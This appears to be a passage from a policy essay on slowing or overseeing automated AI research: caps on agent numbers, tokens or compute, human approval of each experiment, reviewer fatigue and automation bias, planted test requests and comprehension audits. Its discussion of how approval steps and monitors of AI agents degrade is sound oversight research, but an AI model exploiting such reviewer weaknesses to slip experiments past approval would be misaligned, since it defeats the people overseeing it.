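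Other evidence also conflicts. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is a good argument against a σ of zero. But some improvements show up only at scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers it key to the debate whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

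Some economists borrow an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought calculates that, if labour and compute have equal weight, this σ would limit AI software progress to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited research labour. It considers any limit below ten times implausible, because AI researchers can run experiments at a smaller scale or stop them early, and factories have no equivalent. Its own guess corresponds to a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

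For caps, the differences are large. Suppose agents have multiplied a laboratory's research labour by ten while its compute for experiments has stayed the same, and that labour and compute carried equal weight at the start. A cap then halves the labour. The formula gives these results, with the pace before agents set at 1:

| σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 5× labour | Cut from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
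| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 2.41 | 1.95 | 19% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 29% |
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 4.61 | 2.71 | 41% |

If chips and labour are complements, this laboratory already has more labour than its chips can use, so halving the labour would slow research only a little. Slowing it further would require limiting the chips. If they are substitutes, most of the laboratory's speed comes from the agents, and the cap would remove much of it. Whitfill and Wu think a runaway acceleration from software alone is plausible when σ is above 1 (substitutes) and implausible when it is below 1 (complements). So a cap on agents would probably slow research most when a runaway acceleration is plausible, which is also when people most want to slow it.

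The true value probably changes over time. Forethought notes that economists find more substitution over longer periods, since companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. A cap might therefore slow research only a little in the first months, when agents would mostly be waiting for chips, and more later, when the company would otherwise have learned to use agents in place of chips. Agents also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a cap idles some of those agents, this frees chips for experiments, and the cut is smaller than in the table.

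None of these estimates deserves much confidence. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. A company could improve the evidence fairly easily by asking its research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, a modest cap on agents wouldn't slow the company much.

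### A delay or a slower rate

A cap can delay research once, or it can lower the pace of research so that the delay keeps growing. A laboratory that stops for two months and then returns to its old pace will still be two months behind after five years. A laboratory that works at 75% of its old pace will be three months behind after one year and fifteen months behind after five.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar distinction about a much larger acceleration, a century of technological progress in a decade. It argues that if research effort takes a few years to produce results, the delay would postpone the acceleration but not cancel it.

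A delay that recurs with every new model differs from a one-time delay because it lengthens every cycle. Suppose each model makes research 20% faster and a new one arrives every six months, so research speeds up by 44% a year. If a rule adds two months to every cycle, the laboratory completes 1.5 cycles a year instead of two, and research speeds up by about 31%. This assumes that work on the next model stops during the two months. If that work continues with older models, the loss is smaller.

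*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates how much a better model adds to research from how long that addition takes to arrive. In the example, the added delay slows the feedback loop but leaves its strength at 20% per cycle. A cap on what the new model may do could reduce that 20%.

This matters if AI progress is close to the point where it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculate that it reaches this threshold when one extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. If it reached 18% and a cap let only three-quarters of each model's contribution through to research, the effective figure would be 13.5%. Progress would then no longer accelerate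 by itself, which a one-off delay couldn't achieve. These numbers are all very rough, and Naam calculates that the feedback from AI progress to research is only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be to reach the threshold.

Chan and colleagues model what might happen after full automation. Software quality *A* grows as dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where *E* is research labour, λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software means more or better researchers. With average estimates from Ho and Whitfill (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

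A three-month stop at the beginning would move that date from month 17 to month 20. If a rule instead held research labour constant, the same equation implies that each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before: 4.5 months, then 9, then 18. By month 17 the laboratory would have completed a little over two doublings instead of about nine. The model ignores shortages of compute and data, and the estimates behind it are so uncertain that they don't rule out progress fading even without a cap. The contrast still holds, because acceleration that depends on growing research labour can't continue if the labour stops growing.

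Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider, among other policies, limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. This would restrict the growth rate directly, so nobody would need to know whether chips, agents or approvals were the tightest constraint. But the rule would need a trusted measure of capability, and a company cannot know exactly how capable a model is until it has trained it.

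A rule that requires a fixed amount of human time for every experiment also limits growth in the number of experiments. Suppose each approval in the imagined laboratory takes 12 minutes, so that 2,000 approvals a day take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight hours each. If the agents become a hundred times faster, those 50 people can still approve only 2,000 experiments a day. To reach 4,000, the laboratory needs 100 approvers or six-minute reviews, and the shorter reviews may be of little use.

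This limit is less strict than it sounds while companies are hiring quickly. If the number of approvers doubles or triples each year along with the rest of the staff, so does the number of experiments. A company can also move people from other jobs into approval. The limit becomes severe when hiring slows, because faster agents can't make up for a shortage of approvers.

### Better choice of experiments

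One objection is that the limit would not slow research if agents got better at choosing experiments, because 2,000 good ones could be worth more than 3,000 mediocre ones.

Some evidence suggests that agents can choose well. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, its model also did better than the researcher when the researcher had gone wrong, though not when the researcher had chosen well.

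To test the objection, consider the laboratory with chips for 3,000 experiments and approvals for 2,000. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 daily proposals are good. If nobody can tell which, the laboratory finds 300 good ideas without the cap and 200 with it, a loss of a third. If the agents rank the proposals fairly well, so that the top 3,000 contain 375 good ones and the top 2,000 contain 300, the loss is 20%. If they rank the proposals perfectly, the laboratory finds all 400 with or without the cap.

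Selecting experiments by promise reduces how much a cap slows research, because the experiments the cap removes are the least promising. But a laboratory without a cap has the same ranking and also benefits from it, so a fair comparison assumes better selection in both.

Choosing the best experiments can fully offset the cap only while there are fewer good ideas than approvals. Suppose agents propose 40,000 experiments a day and 4,000 are good. A laboratory with perfect ranking would run 3,000 good experiments without the cap and 2,000 with it, so it again loses a third of them.

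Choosing experiments better can also add only so much. If one experiment in ten succeeds today, perfect selection would yield ten times as many successes from the same number of experiments. After that, the number of successes could grow only as fast as the number of approvals, although each success might be worth more.

When approvals are scarce, a company would also do better to run fewer, larger experiments, each testing several ideas at once. Smaller experiments help when chips are the constraint, because the company can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a company that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, and can therefore run a thousand times as many. But if each experiment needs approval, making it smaller gains the company nothing. The larger experiments could well be more informative, but one approval would then cover much more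 research, and a count of approved experiments would understate how much research the company was doing.

The selection of experiments would have to keep improving for several years to cancel the effect of the cap. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year, approvals grow 2.5-fold and experiments stay the same size, then the value of the average experiment under the cap has to grow about 32% a year relative to the average experiment without it. Agents may manage that for a while, but they learn to choose experiments partly from earlier results, and a laboratory under a cap has fewer of those. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the data for skills such as research judgement mostly doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

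## Does human approval of each experiment work?

An approval rule lets a person reject a wasteful or dangerous experiment before it uses any compute. But the rule helps only if reviewers read requests closely enough to refuse the bad ones, and evidence from software and medicine suggests they often won't.

### From request to answer

In the maths example, the agent would send a request before testing the reward for catching mistakes. The request should include the question the experiment is meant to answer, the agent's changes to the code, the size of the model it will train and the compute needed. It should also include a result that would count against the idea. The reviewer needs to see earlier refusals as well, so that an agent can't reword a rejected request and get it approved by another reviewer who doesn't know about the refusal.

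Anthropic's Claude Code has a simpler approval step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original default settings required approval for every command and every file change, so users could not start a large task and walk away. The command shown to the user may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, which can contain any code. The study examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given them too little information to make an informed choice (some reports had both problems).

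A request for an experiment could be accurate but leave out information the reviewer needs. For example, "Train the small model with the new reward settings" leaves out what those settings reward.

The company also has to decide who can refuse an experiment. The researcher who gave the agent its goal understands the request best, but every refusal delays her own project. A colleague from another team has less incentive to approve it but needs longer to understand the request.

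While an agent waits for approval, it can analyse old results or prepare other experiments, but it can't run anything that depends on the reviewer's answer. Suppose each experiment takes two hours and builds on the last. Without an approval rule, the agent runs twelve a day. If reviewers answer instantly but only work from nine to five, it can start about five a day. A request that arrives just after five on a Friday waits nearly 64 hours. Nuro, a self-driving company, already has research agents that work overnight and return finished code by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Under an approval rule, those agents would stop at the first experiment of the night unless a reviewer was awake to answer.

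An approval process also needs a rule for whether an agent may try again after a refusal. Claude Code now uses an automated check in place of most permission prompts. When the check blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it must go back to asking the user. A laboratory could similarly require an agent to stop and talk to its supervisor after several refusals.

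### Fifteen minutes or one minute

Suppose agents send 4,000 requests a day to 200 reviewers, so each reviewer gets 20. At 15 minutes per request, reviewing takes each of them five hours a day, or 1,000 hours in total, which is the full-time work of 125 people. At one minute per request, it takes each reviewer 20 minutes a day.

Few researchers would accept five hours of reviewing a day. If the company allows two hours, the length of a review decides how many experiments can go ahead:

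| Time per request | Daily time for 20 requests | Approvals possible if each reviewer has two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | All 4,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | All 4,000 |
| 15 minutes | 5 hours | 1,600 |
| 30 minutes | 10 hours | 800 |

In a 15-minute review, someone could read the request, look at the changed code and ask a question, but reviews of that length would slow research if the laboratory's chips could run more than 1,600 experiments a day. A one-minute review would be close to a formality, because the reviewer could check only that the request is complete and that nothing in it looks alarming.

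The company can escape this trade-off by having reviewers approve similar experiments together, since many are variations on one another. If the agents group their 4,000 requests into batches of 20 similar ones, each reviewer gets one batch a day and can spend half an hour on it. Total review time falls from 1,000 hours to 100. But the reviewer has to trust that the 20 experiments are similar, and can easily miss one that differs.

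Approving a whole research plan saves even more time and lets agents work through the night. A plan might allow the agent to run up to 50 experiments on the new reward, cap its compute, and require it to stop if the model starts inventing mistakes to correct. But the agent picks its tenth experiment after seeing the first nine, so the reviewer can't know in advance what it will be and has to rely more on the plan's limits than on its list of experiments.

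People seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. But a research reviewer should catch that mistake too, and it is much easier to see in a plan than in one of 50 experiments.

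### How closely people check AI work

An approval rate of 97% for single actions doesn't show whether people would notice a harmful one, since most of the actions are probably harmless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

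Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when agents run longer without interruption. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce a gap even if they reviewed well.

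A research reviewer with 20 requests a day would see fewer prompts than these testers, and reviewing them would be part of her job instead of an interruption. But a flawed experiment is usually harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's own staff now use the automated check by default, so a rule requiring human approval of each experiment would reverse the company's move away from human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

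The best long-term evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues can review before they go in, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

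The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

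The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give. They either approved the extra work quickly or left it to a machine to review.

Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This may mean that the missing reviews hadn't been catching much, but these measures miss many defects and any code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

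The study is a good guide to what would happen to research approvals if requests doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, but a poor guide to how much harm would follow. Somebody usually notices and reports a broken feature, whereas a badly designed experiment can produce a plausible wrong answer that nobody questions. The company could also let code through without human review. An approval rule would forbid that, so reviewers under pressure would probably approve more requests without comment.

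Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share that requested changes halved. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

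The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would justify approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers who became most lenient also cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. Either way, people waited longer for reviews with shorter comments, and a laboratory could easily end up with slower research and less thorough review too.

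Other studies of open-source software differ on how much review AI code gets. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people write with AI close without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. Both could be true if people skip reviewing most AI code but review the rest at length.

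There is less evidence from inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and 46% as many on code with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may have commented less on both because there was so much more code to review.

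### Automation bias

Even an attentive reviewer may defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Every request for approval is a suggestion that the experiment should run.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial to measure this bias in doctors. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers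 Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the bias appeared even though consulting it was optional.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

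A laboratory that chose senior researchers as reviewers would therefore probably do better, but those reviewers would still miss a lot. The experiment also closely resembles how reviewers would get to know a research agent, which would make a run of sensible requests and then an occasional bad one. It might help to show the reviewer the proposed change and have her write down what she expects it to do before she reads the agent's case for it.

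Doctors don't always defer to AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But this similarity doesn't show whether doctors reject the chatbot's advice when it is wrong, which a research reviewer would need to do well.

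### What ethics committees delay and catch

Committees that review research on human subjects have decades of experience approving studies before they begin. They usually judge a whole study plan rather than each patient's treatment, so their work is more like approving an AI agent's research plan than approving each of its experiments.

Institutional review boards are slow by a laboratory's standards. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more applications. After the campuses began giving staff monthly feedback, the median approval time fell from 103 days to 62. The study didn't measure the quality of the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the faster ones were worse.

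The delay also varies widely for the same research. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two studies that went to 35 committees. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, with a range of 0 to 139. A fast track may not help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 12 of the 16 research teams in *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* used expedited ethics review, and it didn't shorten their wait. They complained of infrequent meetings and reviewers who didn't know their kind of research.

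People in the field still disagree about how much delays from ethics review matter. Pearce (2026), who wants patients to have more say over the risks they take, disputes a critic's claim that there is no evidence of ethics review delaying trials. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, he cites a reform that cut review turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. That is good evidence of avoidable delay, but ethics review is only one of many hurdles to starting a trial. Caligiuri and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which review took less than a quarter of the start-up time.

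The committees' feedback is less impressive than one might hope, because it tends to focus more on informed consent than on a study's design or risks. *Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination* reports that when hospitals in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States joined a trial called FAITH, 23 of their committees asked for changes to the wording of the consent form, only four asked for changes to the content of the study protocol, and another 15 wanted more information about the protocol or procedures. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* cites earlier work in which committee members raised informed consent far more consistently (98%) than the balance of risks and benefits (57%) or ways to reduce the risk (21%).

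Consent matters a lot in medicine, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Committees may also deter people from submitting bad studies, and these figures wouldn't count those studies. But reviewers seem to focus on what they can judge from the written application. At an AI lab, they might correct a request's compute estimate without ever asking whether the experiment should happen.

The effort of applying limits how many applications an institutional review board receives. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found that 14 research sites seeking approval for the same study took 45 days on average to prepare and submit their applications, then waited only 14 days for an answer. An AI agent can write a polished application in seconds, so a laboratory would have to set its own limit on the number of applications.

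### Giving reviewers a reason to refuse

The simplest fix is to limit how many requests each reviewer handles per day. With a limit of eight, 200 reviewers can answer 1,600 requests and spend 15 minutes on each. The company has to accept that the other 2,400 will wait or never run, and agents would have to send their best ideas first. Without such a limit, a growing queue pushes reviewers to approve requests in one minute, as seems to have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

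A limit gives reviewers time, but they may not use it. The company could also ask them to write a sentence or two on why the experiment should run and what would make them stop it. Reviewers could have an AI system write this for them, so somebody would occasionally have to ask them to explain their reasons aloud.

Recording refusals also helps a company notice when a reviewer may have stopped reading requests. If a reviewer has approved 3,000 in a row, either the agents are very good or the reviewer isn't reading. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals and rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent requests. A company shouldn't set a target for refusals, though, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting harmless experiments.

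Planted requests would test the approval step better than any refusal rate. The company could slip in a few requests with serious flaws, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch one in twenty, the approval step is a formality, however many people take part. Telling reviewers that some requests are planted might also keep them alert.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts pick a finished piece of research and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on it until somebody could.

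The audits need few interviews when the problem is widespread. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the company's research, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of missing every time is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. If staff fail to understand only 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits.

Nobody has tried such audits in a frontier laboratory, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, and the auditors might depend on the company for work or access. Some older evidence suggests that the threat of an audit would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to automation less.

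An AI system could review the requests instead, which would take less staff time. Anthropic's check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, so AI review seems right for plainly destructive actions. But that check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and doesn't judge whether an experiment is a good idea. People who never see the requests also won't know what their agents are working on.

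### What a quick approval is still good for

A defender of light review could reply that even a one-minute approval leaves a record and gives the company a way to stop new experiments. After an accident, investigators could see who allowed an experiment and what the agent had said about it. If the company got worried, reviewers could withhold approval, and no new experiments would begin, without managers first having to find thousands of running agents.

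Software can provide most of the benefits of a human reviewer. It can log every request automatically and hold back every launch when a manager presses a button. A reviewer adds a named person to hold responsible, which can be unfair to that person. Bodkin and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which someone takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. A reviewer with one minute per request is in roughly that position. The approval record can also mislead outsiders, who may assume that people understand every experiment they approve.

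Still, light review takes little time, and a reviewer will sometimes notice something odd. A company could keep one-minute approvals for the 4,000 daily requests, which would take about 67 hours, and have each of its 200 reviewers spend half an hour a day on a research plan, which would take another 100 hours. The total is a sixth of the time that careful review of every experiment would need, and most of it would go to plans, which Claude Code's users have been much more willing to reject.

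## What does limiting the number of agents do?

A company can limit the number of agents without judging each experiment. It sets a maximum, and its software blocks any more agents from starting once that many are running. At Anthropic, the limit would apply to the roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If most of them came from that platform, each running agent made about 1,100 decisions a day, or one every 80 seconds.

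### Copies, tokens or compute

The obvious approach is to count the agents running at the same time. The count has to include helpers that other agents start. Suppose a researcher starts one agent, which starts ten helpers, each of which starts ten more. A company that counts only the agents people start would record one agent while 111 are running.

Even an accurate count of agents doesn't measure how much work each one does. If faster chips let every agent work twice as quickly, the company gets twice the work from the same number of agents. The company could also let each agent think for longer before acting. A limit on the number of agents therefore encourages a company to run fewer agents and have each do more.

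A limit on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, closes these loopholes, because extra helpers, faster agents and longer thinking all use more tokens per minute. OpenAI set such a limit in the summer of 2026 for three outside investigators using its models to analyse an incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million and finally 400 million. Their agents often started large trees of helpers, but the limit still applied to the total. They found the increases very helpful for working quickly, so the lower limits had probably been slowing them down.

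But some models' tokens are more useful than others'. A company with a fixed token allowance would want to use it on its most capable model, however much compute that model needs. A limit on the compute that runs agents weakens this incentive, because larger models generally need more compute per token.

Anthropic already does some of the accounting that a compute limit would need. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI went to safety work, compared with 6% of the compute for all its AI research. Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted the compute as capability work. A company could therefore exempt safety research from the limit, but it would need a similar rule for mixed work.

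| What the limit counts | How a company could get more research under it |
|---|---|
| Copies running at once | Faster agents, longer thinking, more capable models |
| Tokens per minute | More capable models |
| Compute for running agents | More efficient models and software |

### Why halving the agents doesn't halve the work

If two agents test the same idea without knowing it, the laboratory pays twice for one result. This happens more often as the number of agents grows. A simple formula for such diminishing returns is:

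output = q × N^k

Here *N* is the number of agents, *q* is the productivity of each, and *k* describes how well their work combines. If *k* is 1, twice as many agents do twice the work. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents.

As an illustration, if *k* is 0.5, halving *N* multiplies output by the square root of a half, about 0.71, so the laboratory loses 29% of its output. If better models also double *q* every year, *q* rises by 41% in six months, and output returns to its level before the limit.

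Neither value comes from measurements of research agents. Economists call *k* the "stepping on toes" parameter and usually write it as λ, as in the growth model that Chan and colleagues used. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets it at 0.75 for researchers across the whole economy. The parameter is hard to estimate because research becomes less productive both when more people work at once and when the easy ideas are already taken, and the two effects look much alike in the data. Ho and Whitfill's average estimate of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which seems unlikely for thousands of copies of the same model.

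Another guess, from Redwood Research's essay on Mythos, is that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. The essay estimates that doubling would take a speedup of about eight times in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group. These figures correspond to exponents of 0.43 and 0.33. But both estimates are for faster researchers, and extra copies would probably help less, because a faster researcher can learn from one result before starting the next experiment.

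| *k* | Basis | Output lost by halving *N* | Time to recover if *q* doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | AI Futures Project, for speed | 21% | 4 months |
| 0.43 | Redwood Research, for speed | 26% | 5 months |
| 0.5 | Assumption | 29% | 6 months |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 41% | 9 months |
| 1 | No duplicated work | 50% | 12 months |
| 1.40 | Ho and Whitfill | 62% | 17 months |

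METR may have the best data on this, since Anthropic showed it how spending on agents had changed over time. thezvi quotes METR as saying it observed no strong diminishing returns. But METR was judging whether Anthropic's progress could keep accelerating, not whether the 30,000th agent adds as much as the first. Anthropic could measure *k* more directly by halving the number of agents for some randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their results with other teams'.

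### Experiments with more agents

Researchers have run smaller experiments on adding agents, with mixed results. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI "laboratories" working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, while a single laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2%. The extra laboratories mostly sped up the work. The three passed each milestone sooner, but they cost about $280 in total and sometimes ran similar experiments before they could see each other's results.

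Better organisation can reduce the waste. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of running several research agents that were trying to make small programs run faster on graphics chips. When agents shared their results and had specialised roles, the programs ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than when agents worked independently. Sharing without the roles gave worse results, perhaps because agents that all read the same findings can settle on one approach too early. A laboratory that had lost half its agents could recover some of the loss by organising the rest better, unless it had already done so.

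More agents can also make the result worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several copies of one model working together on exam-style questions. Performance tended to rise and then fall as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, did about 27% worse with eight agents than with one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which reviews similar studies, lists repeated outputs, too little variety and coordination overhead as reasons.

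The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents while holding compute constant. Groups of agents did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains less than 40% of the variation in the results.

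Kim and colleagues gave each group of agents the same total compute as the single agent, so they were testing what happens when agents split a fixed amount of compute. A company would face a similar choice if a rule limited its number of agents but not their total compute. It could give the same compute to fewer agents, and might lose nothing on step-by-step work.

These experiments probably exaggerate the waste in a large company, because they put every agent on one problem. Anthropic's 30,000 agents work on many separate tasks, so they should get in each other's way less. In the theoretical model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), extra agents don't help with a new kind of problem while the work waits for a person to think, but they do let the company handle more routine problems at once. A company with fewer agents would also drop its least valuable work first, as it would under a cap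 on experiments.

### A fixed limit weakens as models improve

Suppose a company halves its agents and keeps the limit there for a year. With *k* at 0.5 and *q* doubling, its output ends the year 41% higher than before the limit. Without the limit, the company might have tripled its agents. In that case, the limit leaves it with a sixth as many agents and 59% less output than it would have had. So the same limit can hold research back more each year even as research gets faster. Anyone who wants research to stay below a certain pace has to keep lowering the limit.

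To hold output steady with these values, the company would have to cut its number of agents by three quarters every year, from 30,000 to 7,500 and then to 1,875. If *k* is 0.75, it would only have to cut to about 11,900 in the first year. The more agents duplicate each other's work, the more of them the company has to remove to reduce its output by a given amount.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time, because companies keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli compares this to population growth among automated researchers. Pooling four estimates, he puts the improvement at about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, nine months after halving the compute for its agents, a company could run as many as it did before. To keep the amount of agent work constant, it would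 have to cut the compute by 60% a year.

A company could publish a schedule of cuts in advance, which is simple and hard to argue with later. But the schedule could easily be wrong. Tadepalli's range for the yearly improvement is about 1.5 to 7.5 times, so the right yearly cut could be from a third to almost nine-tenths.

Resetting the limit whenever a new model arrives would be more accurate. The company could give the old and new models the same set of research tasks and find out how many agents running the new model do the work of 1,000 running the old one. If 400 are enough, it would lower the limit by 60%. The staff who run the test would have a reason to make the new model look weak, since a weak result means a higher limit. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the tasks and check the results. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it improves the software around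 the model.

### How much activity people can follow

A limit might also keep the agents' activity small enough for people to follow. At Anthropic's current scale, this would require a far stricter limit than slowing research would. The system that reviews agents' records afterwards flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated checking, and people see about 50 of them. If the number of flags is proportional to the number of agents, halving the agents would still leave 50,000 flagged records a week. The company would have to cut its 30,000 agents to 15 for people to see every flagged record while still reading only 50. In practice, it would do better to assign more people to reading and make the flags more selective.

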